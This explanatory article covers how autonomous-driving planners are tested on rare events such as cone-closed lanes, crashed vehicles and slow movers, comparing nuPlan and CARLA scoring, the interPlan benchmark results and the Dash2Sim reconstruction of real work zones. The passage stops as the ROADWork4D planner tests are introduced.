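# Cones, Barriers and Slow-Moving Vehicles as Rare Events in Autonomous Driving Evaluation

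## Rare events in driving tests

Tests of automated driving cover both ordinary traffic and situations that a vehicle rarely meets. In one such situation, the vehicle's stored map shows a street with two open lanes in each direction, but overnight a road crew has set a slanting line of orange cones across the right-hand lane and parked a truck behind them. A human driver slows down, checks the lane to the left, moves over and moves back after passing the truck. A system that only follows the centre of the mapped lane cannot do this, so it either stops at the first cone and stays there or drives into the cones.

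Researchers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle. The driving policy, or planner, decides where the ego vehicle goes and how fast. It may use hand-written rules, a trained network or both. A work zone is a stretch of road where cones, barrels, barriers, signs or workers temporarily change the layout. Commercial systems still have trouble there. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) describes work zones as a persistent failure mode, and Waymo, the robotaxi operator, has issued recalls over poles, gates and closed freeway lanes.

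### The long tail

Long-tail events each make up a very small share of driving, but there are a great many kinds of them. On a chart that ranks driving situations from most to least frequent, a few common ones, such as following another car or waiting at a red light, form tall bars at the left. The long, low strip to their right is the long tail. If 1,000 kinds of situation each occurred once in a million miles, testing any single one would look like wasted effort. Together, however, they would occur once every 1,000 miles, or once a month for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year.

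Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAD*, had annotators inspect 423,798 images from 11 existing driving datasets and mark every instance of 90 rare classes of object or scene. *SearchAD* defines rarity by frequency in driving data, regardless of how common something is elsewhere. Pets, for example, are common, but very few driving images contain one. Of the 90 classes, 30 each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or fewer than one image in 1,300. Mostipak, in *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, an article from the software company Voxel51, reports 14 donkeys, in 9 of those images.

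Estimates of rarity depend on the unit counted. SearchAD counts images, while *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts miles and puts long-tail situations at about 0.03% of a large sample of driving logs.

Collecting more data on the same roads does little to help, because rare events remain the same share of the data. As Mostipak points out, doubling a dataset adds a few examples of a rare class and far more of the common ones. For the donkeys, doubling would add about 9 images, along with a third of a million others. Benchmark builders who want rare events have to search for them, stage them or insert them by hand.

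### Common objects, rare events

An event can be rare because of an object, a layout or a behaviour. A donkey on the verge is a rare object, and it is mainly a perception problem because a detector that was not trained on donkeys may miss it. A rare layout is an unusual arrangement of familiar things, such as a lane that ends at a row of cones or two crashed cars at an angle across the road. A rare behaviour is a movement that drivers seldom make, such as crossing a double yellow line to get past a work zone. Ghosh and colleagues show this example among the scenes they rebuilt from dashcam footage.

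Mostipak instead separates rare classes from rare scenarios, in which common things combine in an uncommon way, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder. *CODA*, a 2022 dataset of difficult road images, divides objects further into new kinds, such as a dog on the road, and odd examples of familiar kinds, such as an unusual cyclist. The division into objects, layouts and behaviours is more useful here because it separates what the sensors must recognise from how the planner must respond.

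Traffic cones are common objects, although the SearchAD dataset includes them in its 90 rare classes. Embacher and colleagues name them among the more frequent of those classes. An annotator marks each object by drawing a rectangle, called a box, around it. Mostipak puts the number of boxes at roughly 125,000 for cones and 32 for firefighters. SearchAD has 513,265 boxes in its training and validation images, so cones account for about a quarter of them. The *data card nuScenes*, a summary sheet for the widely used nuScenes dataset, lists 97,959 boxes for cones and 152,087 for barriers, compared with 503 for wheelchairs. Cones and barriers together make up more than a fifth of all the boxes listed there.

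Cones are also easier to find than the temporarily invalid road markings and signs in a work zone. Embacher and colleagues tested how well image-search models retrieve each class, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that rises as the right images appear nearer the top of the results. When searching from a text description, the best model overall scored 59.11% for traffic cones, 0.99% for temporarily invalid road markings and 0.13% for temporarily invalid signs. Part of that gap reflects how often each class appears, since common classes are generally easier to retrieve.

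None of these figures counts closed lanes. If twenty cones stay in view over ten annotated images, the dataset gains 200 boxes but only one work zone. The cones may also stand on the pavement or across the opposite carriageway, where the ego vehicle can ignore them. Cones are common, but a line of cones that closes the ego vehicle's lane is rare, so a system can learn from tens of thousands of cones and still have almost no examples of the manoeuvre that the closed lane requires.

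### Why testers use obstacles and slow vehicles

A static obstacle is an object in or beside the lane that will not move, such as a cone, a barrier, a gate, a parked car or a crashed vehicle. A slow mover is a road user travelling far below the speed of traffic, such as a cyclist, a work vehicle or a police car holding traffic back. Both recur in the benchmarks.

A planner usually receives a map of lanes and a route along them, and in ordinary traffic the map is right. When cones close a lane, the map no longer matches the scene, and the planner has to give priority to the scene. Scoring software that treats every mapped lane as drivable will also miss the closure, and will count a vehicle on the wrong side of the cones as still on the road. Ghosh and colleagues dealt with this by counting as drivable only the lane segments that the human driver in the recording used.

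Lane-following also fails when cones, barriers or slow-moving vehicles block the lane. nuPlan, one of the two simulators used in much of this research, replays and modifies recorded driving from four cities. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) observe that simple lane-following solves nuPlan's original benchmark almost perfectly, with little interaction with other traffic. Testing planners on a blocked lane separates those that can go around obstacles from those that can't, which the original benchmark cannot do.

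The ego vehicle must also predict whether a stationary vehicle ahead will move again. A car waiting at a red light, a parked car and a crashed car may all have the same outline and a speed of zero, but the ego vehicle should wait behind the first and go round the other two. Waiting behind a parked car blocks the street, but pulling out round a queue is a much more serious mistake because it may put the vehicle head-on into oncoming traffic. Crashes are especially hard for a policy trained on recordings because, as Hallgarten and colleagues note, real datasets contain few if any vehicles whose outlines overlap. Slow-moving vehicles similarly require different responses. The ego vehicle should usually overtake a cyclist travelling at 15 km/h when there is room, but it should stay behind a police car that is holding traffic back at the same speed.

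The last reason cones are popular in benchmarks is that they are convenient to test. A simulated cone needs only a position, whereas a simulated pedestrian or merging car needs a model of how people behave, and a bad model can spoil the test. Researchers can also obtain the scene without putting anyone at risk. Hallgarten and colleagues give the contrasting example of recording an emergency stop for a child who runs into the street, which would be dangerous and unethical. Scoring is simple too, because the vehicle passes the obstacle, hits it or gets stuck. However, the popularity of cones in benchmarks is not evidence that they cause more crashes than, for example, a car that cuts in at freeway speed.

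### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test takes a recording of a human driver, asks the policy for a path at some moment, and measures how far that path lies from the one the human took. The usual measure is the average distance error:

average distance error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

where each d is the distance in metres between the proposed and the recorded position at one moment. The proposed path never changes what happens next. The recording simply runs on.

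Xu and colleagues object that this measure compares the plan with a single recorded future, although several futures may be reasonable. At a lane closure, this can make a collision score better than a safe stop. In a worked example, the ego vehicle travels at 10 m/s and cones close its lane 45 m ahead. Over the next five seconds, the recorded driver keeps that speed and drifts left, and is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 m from the original path at the five one-second marks. A plan that goes straight into the cones has errors of those sizes, which average 1.8 m. Another plan brakes at 2 m/s² and stops 20 m short of the cones. By the fifth second it is 25 m behind the recorded car, and its average error is about 11 m, roughly six times that of the plan that hits the cones.

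A policy can do well on some open-loop tests with little information about the road. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on nuScenes in which extending the vehicle's past motion gave strong results without any camera images. Past motion predicts the next few seconds well in steady traffic but poorly just before a row of cones.

In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in simulation. The simulator gives the policy the current scene, and the policy returns a path. The simulator then moves the ego vehicle a short way along that path and updates everything else, and the cycle repeats several times a second. If the policy decides late, the vehicle is closer to the cones at the next step and has fewer options. Closed-loop tests also clearly show when a vehicle gets stuck, which open-loop tests can barely detect. Hallgarten and colleagues regard closed-loop evaluation as indispensable for interactive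 driving, partly because earlier studies found that open-loop results did not align with closed-loop ones.

Many closed-loop tests use a privileged planner, which receives the true position of every object from the simulator. A dirty lens or a missed detection cannot cause its failures, so they are evidence about planning. But when a privileged planner steers round a cone, the test does not show whether a real vehicle would have detected the cone in time, and cones can be small in a camera image. In SearchAD, the object category, which includes cones, beacons, hydrants and trolleys, has a median box size below 28 by 28 pixels.

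A driving test must also specify how other road users behave. Replayed traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does, so if the ego vehicle stops for cones where the original driver carried on, the car behind may run into it. In reactive traffic, simulated drivers adjust their speed to the vehicle in front, which prevents the most absurd collisions but introduces other unrealistic behaviour. Hallgarten and colleagues found that nuPlan's reactive cars ignore a vehicle in the neighbouring lane, even where the two lanes are about to merge, yet brake as soon as it enters their own. Pedestrians in nuPlan follow their recordings in either case. Static obstacles behave the same under both kinds of traffic, but the cars that the ego vehicle must merge between do not, so a fair interpretation of a lane-closure result has to consider which kind the test used.

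### Two reference planners

Much of this work uses two rule-based planners as baselines. The older is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000 in a study of congested traffic. As a planner, it follows the centre of its lane and controls only speed. On an empty road it accelerates smoothly towards a target speed. Behind another vehicle it keeps a safe distance, which grows with its speed and with how quickly the gap is closing. IDM often also controls the reactive cars in the simulation, so it may drive both the car under test and the traffic around it.

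IDM cannot move sideways, so it can follow its own rule correctly and still stay stuck behind an obstacle or a slow vehicle. At a closed lane, it can at best treat the obstacle as a stopped leading vehicle and wait behind it. Behind a street sweeper moving at 10 km/h, it settles at 10 km/h for as long as the sweeper keeps that speed.

PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses between several candidate paths. It also starts from the centre of the lane and uses IDM to generate several possible speeds, which it combines with small sideways offsets. Five speeds and three offsets, for instance, would give 15 candidates. It simulates each candidate a short way into the future, scores each one and drives the best. Hallgarten and colleagues give it a score of 92 out of 100 on a standard set of common nuPlan scenes, although it cannot change lanes.

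The offsets let PDM-Closed edge past a parked car that sticks out a little into the lane. If cones block the full width, however, every candidate either hits them or stops, and a planner of this design can only choose among its candidates. Hallgarten and colleagues also report that PDM-Closed judges its speed options over only 2 seconds. At 15 m/s, that covers 30 m of road, less than the 37.5 m a vehicle needs to stop from that speed when braking at 3 m/s².

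### How the scores work

The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 100. It multiplies a weighted average by a series of gates:

nuPlan score = 100 × (g₁ × g₂ × …) × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each s is a mark between 0 and 1, and each w is its weight. The marks cover progress along the route, compliance with the speed limit, comfort and time to collision, which is the number of seconds left before an impact if everyone holds course. Each g is a gate that falls to 0 when the vehicle commits a serious fault. Hallgarten and colleagues list these faults as collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and standing still for too long.

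This example uses equal weights for simplicity, although nuPlan's are unequal. One ego vehicle covers 60% of the expected distance, stops calmly behind the cones and is still within the time limit for standing when the scene ends. Its marks of 0.6, 1, 1 and 1 average 0.9, so it scores 90. Another ego vehicle drives round the cones and makes full progress but causes a collision with an oncoming car, so it scores 0 regardless of its other marks. The score of 90 overstates the first vehicle's performance, since it never got past the obstacle, and would drop to 0 if the scene ran long enough to trigger the standing-still gate. Where the only way round an obstacle is through the oncoming lane, the correct manoeuvre also counts as a fault unless the testers switch off the wrong-direction gate.

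CARLA, the other widely used simulator, has artificial towns instead of recorded streets, and many of the systems tested there drive from simulated sensor data. Its driving score for one route is

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1. In earlier versions of the CARLA leaderboard, its public competition, each fault multiplies P by a fixed number below 1:

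P = p₁ⁿ¹ × p₂ⁿ² × …

Here p₁ is the factor for one type of fault and n₁ is the number of times the vehicle committed it. Suppose the factor for hitting a static obstacle is 0.65. A vehicle that stops safely behind a barrier 60% of the way along its route and never moves again has R = 60 and P = 1, so it scores 60. A vehicle that hits the barrier, scrapes past and finishes the route scores 100 × 0.65 = 65.

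CARLA's formula can therefore rank the collision above the safe stop, whereas nuPlan's would give a stop 90 and an at-fault crash 0. To interpret either score, readers need to know whether the vehicle stopped or crashed.

Version 2.1 of the leaderboard changed the penalty to a fraction:

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

where each c is a cost for one type of fault. With a cost of 0.6 for a static collision, one impact on a completed route gives 62.5, close to the 65 of the older formula. Three impacts give 35.7, against 27.5 before. Repeated faults weigh less under the newer formula, so two driving scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

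## interPlan: obstacles added to recorded traffic

PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, won the nuPlan challenge. It also scores 92 out of 100 on Val14, a set of scenes from the nuPlan recordings commonly used to compare planners. A planner that cannot get around a closed lane can only score that high if the scenes rarely contain one. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) likewise calls Val14 comparatively easy, because a few lane-following proposals from IDM essentially solve it, which leaves little room to tell good planners apart.

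Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan in 2024 to test what Val14 leaves out. They edit nuPlan recordings to add events that the recording vehicle never met, while keeping the real street's lanes and map. They chose editing because staging such events on real roads is costly and scenes built from scratch may not be realistic.

### How a recording becomes a rare event

Each scene keeps the recorded street and the ego vehicle's recorded position and speed. In construction zones, the designers add traffic cones that block the lane ahead. In "nudge" scenes, they add a parked vehicle that the ego vehicle can edge past, and in "overtake" scenes, one that it can pass only by using the oncoming lane. Accident sites contain crashed vehicles with overlapping outlines, arranged like common rear-end collisions or collisions with crossing traffic.

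Other scenes add pedestrians, who step into the street where a bus has stopped at the roadside. Unlike nuPlan's usual pedestrians, who follow their recordings, these start to cross when the ego vehicle approaches, so the planner always has a chance to react. The designers also chose places where a careful driver would expect someone to cross, such as bus stops.

interPlan forces lane changes by moving the destination. In one scene, the ego vehicle has to cross three lanes to reach its new goal. interPlan then fills the lanes with cars at random positions, no more than 33 m apart in high-density traffic, 50 m in medium and 100 m in low.

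The cars also differ in how readily they give way. nuPlan's default cars brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane. Hallgarten and colleagues added assertive cars, which react only once the ego vehicle has merged completely. Of the ten scenes at each density, three have only default cars, three have only assertive ones and four mix the two at random. The planner has no information about which kind it faces, so starting to merge and waiting for the other car to brake works in some scenes and causes a crash in others.

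The original set has 80 scenes, ten for each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, nudging, overtaking, and lane changes in low, medium and high traffic density. Every planner tested was trained only on unedited nuPlan recordings. The usual training method, imitating recorded human driving, would hardly work on interPlan because no human drove the edited scenes.

The designers placed the obstacles by hand or by simple rules, which Hallgarten and colleagues acknowledge limits the number of scenes. The ten construction zones are therefore not a sample of real ones, and passing seven of them does not show that a planner would pass 70% of the work zones in any city. The planners are also privileged, so even a perfect score would not show that a real vehicle could detect the cones.

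### The rule for getting stuck

Under the ordinary nuPlan score, an ego vehicle that stops calmly behind cones can get 90 if the scene ends soon enough. interPlan adds a gate that gives the same vehicle 0. The modified score is

interPlan score = 100 × G × p × A

where G is the product of nuPlan's existing gates, p is 1 if the vehicle makes enough progress to pass the obstacle and 0 if it gets stuck, and A is the weighted average of the marks. One new mark enters A, the share of the required lane changes that the vehicle completed. A vehicle that makes one of three changes gets a mark of 1/3. In overtaking and accident scenes, where the only way past leads through the oncoming lane, Hallgarten and colleagues switch off the penalty for driving in the wrong direction.

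The two additions affect the score very differently. A vehicle that fails to pass the cones loses its whole score, but one that fails to change lanes loses only one mark in the average and can still collect points for comfort, speed and keeping its distance.

A score of zero can also mean either a safe stop or a crash. That suits a test of whether the planner can get through, but readers cannot count the zeros as collisions. In one accident scene, for example, PDM-Closed stops before the crashed cars, a much milder failure than driving into them.

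### Searching recordings for difficult scenes

Hallgarten and colleagues also tried a simpler method, searching the existing data for difficult scenes. They ran PDM-Closed on Val14 and collected the 51 scenes in which it scored below 60. Most of these scenes were useless as tests of rare events.

In 20 cases, the problem was in the simulation. In 13 of these, the ego vehicle started too close to an obstacle or off the road, and in the other seven an object suddenly appeared in front of it. Another eight cases contained unrealistic traffic, such as simulated cars that ran a red light. In 13 more, PDM-Closed made a basic mistake in an ordinary situation, such as getting stuck at a stop line or clipping the edge of the road in a tight turn.

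Of the remaining ten, six were collisions with pedestrians who could not react because they were following their recordings, and four were collisions at merges where nuPlan's cars ignored the neighbouring lane. None of the 51 scenes was a construction zone, an accident site or an interactive lane change. Hallgarten and colleagues then widened the search to every scene with a lane-change label and a score below 90. These scenes scored low because the vehicle got stuck in pick-up zones or drove slowly or uncomfortably, and none of their routes required the lane change.

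Low scores are therefore a poor way to find rare events, at least in this simulator, because simulation faults lower scores too. The search does not rule out useful events in recordings. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), which compares planners on Val14 and interPlan, reports that Val14 has only 1,118 scenes. If long-tail events made up 0.03% of scenes, the share of driving that WOD-E2E reports, Val14 would contain about a third of one event on average. Searching a much larger collection could give a different result.

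### The results of 2024

Hallgarten and colleagues tested eight existing planners. PDM-Closed came first, but its score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42 on interPlan. It scored 18 on construction zones and 0 on accident sites. Its small sideways offsets were enough to get past some obstacles, but in the overtaking scenes it passed only one of ten parked cars, the one in the scene without oncoming traffic.

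They also built hybrids in which a large language model chooses a manoeuvre once a second from a short list: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake the obstacle, or stop and wait. PDM-Closed then carries out the manoeuvre, recalculating its path ten times a second. This lets PDM-Closed use the neighbouring lane. The table compares two of these hybrids with three of the rule-based planners, including IDM+MOBIL, which adds a rule to IDM for deciding when a lane change is safe.

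| | IDM | IDM+MOBIL | PDM-Closed | GPT-3.5 hybrid | Llama-7B hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 0 | 21 | 18 | 52 | 27 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Jaywalkers | 66 | 66 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Nudge | 0 | 0 | 74 | 25 | 93 |
| Overtake | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 28 |
| Lane change, low density | 61 | 71 | 62 | 76 | 81 |
| Lane change, medium density | 61 | 21 | 62 | 34 | 48 |
| Lane change, high density | 61 | 70 | 62 | 69 | 80 |
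| **Overall** | 31 | 31 | 42 | 40 | 53 |
| Rate of reaching the goal lane | 0% | 52% | 0% | 47% | 43% |

The overall score of 42 overstates how well PDM-Closed handles these events. It scored 62 in each of the three lane-change types, although it never reached the goal lane. It stayed in its own lane, drove smoothly, hit nothing and lost points only for the missed lane changes. Its scores on the other five types average (18 + 0 + 48 + 74 + 9) / 5 = 29.8. If failing to reach the goal lane were also scored zero, as getting stuck behind cones is, its overall score would drop to about 19.

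IDM and IDM+MOBIL both score 31 overall, but IDM never changed lanes, while IDM+MOBIL reached the goal lane 52% of the time. IDM+MOBIL gained points for its successful lane changes and lost them again through collisions and driving outside the permitted area. Hallgarten and colleagues trace some of the collisions to a controller that swerved from side to side during the lane change, and others to cars approaching from behind that the planner wrongly expected to brake. The overall scores don't show that only IDM+MOBIL attempts lane changes.

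The GPT-3.5 hybrid scores 52 on construction zones, the highest of any planner in the 2024 study and nearly three times the score of PDM-Closed, but its overall score is lower, at 40. It lost 49 points on nudging and 28 on lane changes in medium traffic, and its collision-avoidance rate in the lane-change scenes was 77%, compared with 100% for PDM-Closed. A third hybrid, with the larger Llama-13B model, scored 36 on construction zones and 48 overall. The three hybrids rank in opposite orders on construction zones and overall, so the one with the best overall score is the worst of the three for a city with many roadworks.

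The language models were also particularly weak at obstacles. The hybrids often switched between overtaking and waiting for oncoming traffic until they got stuck, and the chosen manoeuvre did not always match the model's written analysis of the scene. When Hallgarten and colleagues had language models output the path directly, the vehicle mostly held a constant heading, and all three versions scored 0 on all five types that involve obstacles or pedestrians. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of what a current language model could do.

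Each type has ten scenes, so a single scene changing from failure to success can raise a planner's score for that type by up to ten points. A planner can also pass a scene by accident. PDM-Open, a learned planner that ignores surrounding vehicles, got past the parked car in one overtaking scene only because it failed to follow a bend in the lane. It scored 8 points as a result, almost as many as PDM-Closed earned there.

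### The larger release

The interPlan software now includes 335 scenes and a filter, "interplan10", that selects the ten scenes per type used in the original study. Papers use both sets under the same name. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling*, tested their Flow Planner on all 335 scenes, and *G2DP* (2026) also uses the full set. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* uses the original 80.

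Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, tested many of the same planners on both.

| | All 335 scenes | Ten per type |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 69.64 | 41.81 |
| Flow Planner | 61.82 | 35.42 |
| AWM-Planner | 58.74 | 45.92 |
| PLUTO | 57.74 | 42.87 |

PDM-Closed scores almost 28 points higher on the larger set, with no change to the planner. If the overall score is a plain average over scenes, PDM-Closed must average about 78 on the 255 scenes outside the smaller set, so most of them are much easier for it. It ranks first on the 335 scenes, but on the original ten-per-type set it falls behind PLUTO, which learned from recorded driving, and AWM-Planner, which Nie and colleagues trained against simulated traffic designed to make it fail. A planner with an "interPlan score" of 62 on the larger set can therefore score 35 on the original scenes.

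Nie and colleagues also replayed the original human drive in the edited scenes. The replay scored 93.53 on Val14 with recorded traffic, but 14.76 on the full interPlan set. The recorded driver had no reason to avoid cones or pedestrians that were added later, so the low score confirms that the edits change what the ego vehicle has to do. The replay does not measure how well a human would drive if they could see the new obstacles. Without that measurement, it is hard to say how far a planner's score of 42 falls below competent driving.

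### Planners since 2024

The hybrid planner in *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) passed most of the obstacle scenes that PDM-Closed had failed. It combines PDM-Closed with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into paths that resemble recorded driving. The planner simulates and scores candidate paths from both sources. If only one source scores poorly, it takes the other's path. If both score poorly, it takes the diffusion model's path, because that model's candidates are more varied and one may lead past the obstacle. If both score reasonably well, it chooses using a running record of their earlier scores.

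SAH-Drive scored 64 on the ten-per-type set, with 72 on construction zones, 44 on accident sites and 78 on overtaking. When Fan and colleagues tested the parts separately, the rule-based part scored 18 on construction zones and the learned part scored 79, so the learned paths account for the improvement at cones. The full system scored 64, 63 and 63 on the lane-change types, barely different from the rule-based part's 62, 62 and 63. Almost all of the gain came from the other five types, where SAH-Drive averaged about 64, compared with 30 for PDM-Closed in 2024.

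Planners that get past obstacles can do poorly in other scenarios. Diffusion-ES, an earlier planner that searches through many paths from a diffusion model, scored 71 on construction zones and 51 on accident sites but only 13 on jaywalkers, where Fan and colleagues report collisions with pedestrians who suddenly appeared. IDM, which cannot pass a single cone in its lane, scored 66 on jaywalkers. SAH-Drive scored 47, close to PDM-Closed's 48. SAH-Drive's planning step can also take up to about one second. A simulator can pause during that time, but on a real road a vehicle at 10 m/s would travel 10 m.

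STR2, a larger learned planner trained on more data, did not achieve a similar gain. It scored 93 on Val14 but only 46 on interPlan, four points above PDM-Closed. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of long-tail scenes in the nuPlan recordings. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training STR2 on data with more such scenes.

It is also unclear how much understanding of traffic the benchmark requires. Hallgarten and colleagues attributed the 2024 failures partly to planners' lack of understanding of the world, and hoped that language models would supply it. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, instead fixed specific limitations of PDM-Closed, which sets its possible routes only at the start of the scene. Their rule-based planner, RAD, searches for routes again at every step and adds neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic.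 It also favours paths that end nearer the goal and chooses from typical paths taken from recordings. When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for driving in the wrong direction or outside the usual driving area.

With these changes, the score rose from 42 to 72. Adding a language-model planner raised it by only two points, to 74, and the language-model planner alone scored 40. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty in such benchmarks is geometric. The planner needs a path round the obstacle among its options, but often doesn't need to understand why the obstacle is there. The evidence for this is strong for interPlan, although RAD's designers already knew what kind of scene the benchmark contains, and a rule for blocked lanes is well suited to a test full of them. A real work zone may also require the driver to interpret a worker's hand signal, which a planner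 can't do by searching for lanes.

Some learned planners did not take cones and barriers as input, even though the simulator can provide the exact position of every cone. PlanTF, which scored 9 on construction zones in the comparison by Fan and colleagues, originally took in moving road users but not static objects. When Ghosh and colleagues added static objects to the input of a version of PlanTF, its score on Test14-hard, a set of difficult unedited nuPlan scenes, rose from 59.73 to 68.49.

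### Road users controlled by language models

interPlan's cars and pedestrians still follow simple rules. In July 2026, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced SemanticPlan, which adds road users controlled by a language model to nuPlan scenes. Each one receives a written role, such as a worker who has to move cones, along with a description and picture of its surroundings. Every two seconds it chooses a direction and speed or an action such as picking up an object, and the simulator turns the choice into physically plausible movement.

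SemanticPlan has more than 50 scenario types and 230 scenes. In one, workers move cones to clear space for traffic, so the obstacle changes as the ego vehicle approaches. Others contain a slow wedding convoy, people drying crops on half of the road, and a sprinkler truck working slowly in the centre lane. The designers began with about 80 ideas and dropped those that depend mainly on appearance, such as potholes and small debris. Like interPlan, SemanticPlan therefore relies on its designers' imagination and does little to test perception.

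On the benchmark's collision-focused track, PDM-Closed scored 0.644 out of 1, and PDM-Hybrid, a version with a learned component, came first with 0.651. These scores are not comparable with interPlan's because Gu and colleagues multiply progress along the route by measures of safety and of staying on the road. The results also pool all the scenario types on this track, so they do not show whether a planner handled the moving cones or the slow convoy.

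The simulated road users do not react to the planner in the collision tests. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues generated their movements in advance and replayed them for every planner. The road users respond live only in a second part, which tests whether the ego vehicle follows police instructions, honks appropriately and keeps out of certain areas. A full run of that part took 15.1 hours, compared with 1.5 for the collision tests. In a separate check on ten scenario types, the simulated road users carried out their intended behaviour in 88.9% of cases, so a small share of scenes may not contain the event they are labelled with.

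The live tests again show the trade-off between stopping and getting through. IDM alone scored 0.353, and adding a language model to choose lane changes and other responses raised the score slightly, to 0.389. When Gu and colleagues also let the model order stops, the penalty for entering forbidden areas in the general scenes fell from 0.561 to 0.146, but progress in those scenes fell from 0.600 to 0.395. The overall score dropped to 0.309, below that of IDM alone.

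## ROADWork4D: work zones rebuilt from dashcam video

interPlan's designers chose where to put every cone. ROADWork4D instead contains real work zones, laid out by road crews. Ghosh and colleagues published it in June 2026 together with Dash2Sim, the software that produced it. Dash2Sim turns an ordinary dashcam video of a drive through a work zone into a scene for the nuPlan simulator, including the lanes, the cones and the other traffic.

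Work zones are dangerous for human drivers too. Crashes in US work zones killed 850 people in 2024, down from 905 in 2023, according to the Federal Highway Administration's factsheet *2026 National Work Zone Awareness Week* (2026). Of the 763 fatal crashes in 2024, 169 involved a rear-end collision, a typical result of meeting slow or stopped traffic. These figures cover all vehicles, so they don't measure the safety of automated driving.

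### The source videos

The videos come from an earlier dataset, *ROADWork*. Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2024) started with about 45 million frames that smartphones inside vehicles had recorded for road inspection. They ran two object detectors with a low confidence threshold so that they would miss few work zones. This produced about 100,000 candidate frames, many of them false alarms, from which people picked 5,078 by hand, or about one in 8,900 of the original frames. Those frames led to 4,375 thirty-second videos.

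Some of the videos show the manoeuvres that ordinary driving data lacks. In one, the driver changes lanes twice, first at a sign and then at a row of drums. In another, cones behind a work vehicle show that it will not move, and traffic has to pass it on the side of the oncoming lane. Other scenes are much easier. Annotators tagged about 80% of ROADWork's images as active work zones, and their definition includes work that affects only the pavement.

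Dash2Sim uses videos of daytime driving in good weather, so the dataset has no night scenes. The Federal Highway Administration reports that more than half of the fatal work-zone crashes in 2024 happened at night.

### From video to simulation

A single camera does not record scale. A cone 5 m away and a cone twice as tall 10 m away look the same size in the image, so a video can give the shape of a scene without its size. The dashcam's GPS doesn't solve this, because it often places the vehicle in the next block. Dash2Sim therefore retrieves Google Street View panoramas from nearby, which come with known positions, and reconstructs the scene from the panoramas and the video together. It then converts each point x in the reconstruction to a real position X:

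X = sRx + t

where s is the scale, R is a rotation and t is a shift. Dash2Sim chooses the values that bring the panoramas closest to their known positions. For example, if two panoramas are 2 units apart in the reconstruction and 10 m apart in reality, s is 5 m per unit, and a cone 3 units ahead of the vehicle is 15 m ahead.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this step on nuScenes drives, whose true positions are known, and the scale was within 0.3% of the correct value. When they used simulated consumer GPS positions instead of the panoramas' positions, the scale was off by about 60%. When they also left out the Street View images, reconstruction failed on more than half of the drives. The map position is less accurate than the scale, with a remaining error of 3 to 9 m.

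The next step adds the objects. A detector trained on ROADWork finds cones, barrels, barriers and signs in the images. A second model follows each object through the video, and a third estimates its position and size in three dimensions. Dash2Sim then smooths the positions over time and discards objects with implausible sizes.

Cones are hard to locate precisely. Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on a separate work-zone dataset with laser-measured positions. Even with laser measurements to help with depth, average precision was only 0.13 for cones and 0.33 for barrels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those scores are for individual images, and tracking objects over many frames may improve them. Still, an error of half a metre in a cone's position can make a gap appear or disappear in the reconstructed work zone.

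The lanes come from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. It does not show temporary lane closures, which suits the test because a vehicle's stored map may not show them either. However, it also has errors unrelated to roadworks. One street has two lanes on the map but four in the video, and some junctions lack the curved lane that drivers use to turn. The scenes also contain no traffic-light information.

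### Checking scenes with the human driver's path

Dash2Sim rebuilt 4,244 of the 4,375 videos, too many to inspect by hand. Ghosh and colleagues checked the scenes by replaying the human driver's path in each one and scoring it as if a planner had chosen it, with the other traffic following its recorded movements. The drivers had completed their routes without incident, so a low score probably means that the reconstruction or the map contains an error. For example, Dash2Sim may have placed a non-existent cone in the vehicle's path. Only the 2,201 scenes (52%) that scored above 90 went into the driving test. They come from 17 US cities.

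As a result, each scene has at least one path that scores above 90. interPlan has no such reference for competent driving.

The filter also removes some accurate scenes. nuPlan takes points off for hard braking, sharp steering, near misses and driving in the oncoming lane, even where cones leave no other way through. On Test14-hard, the set of difficult nuPlan recordings, the replayed human drives score 85, which would not pass the filter. The remaining 2,201 work zones are therefore probably calmer than the original 4,244, with fewer scenes where the driver had to use the oncoming lane. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar mix of cities before and after filtering and took this as a sign that the check is not systematically biased, but the mix of manoeuvres could still have changed.

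Some errors can also pass the check. On a wide road, a sideways error of 3.7 m, about the width of a US lane, can move the replayed vehicle from one mapped lane into the next without lowering its score. The cones come from the same reconstruction, so they shift by the same amount, but the map stays where it is. The planner then has to deal with misplaced lane lines as well as the closure.

### Scores in the rebuilt work zones

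Ghosh and colleagues tested three learned planners that imitate recorded human driving: PlanTF, Diffusion Planner and Pluto. They trained all three on a million samples of nuPlan driving and none of the rebuilt work zones. They also tested PDM-Closed, which uses rules, and a hybrid version of Pluto with a rule-based safety mechanism. All the planners are privileged, so none had to detect the cones.

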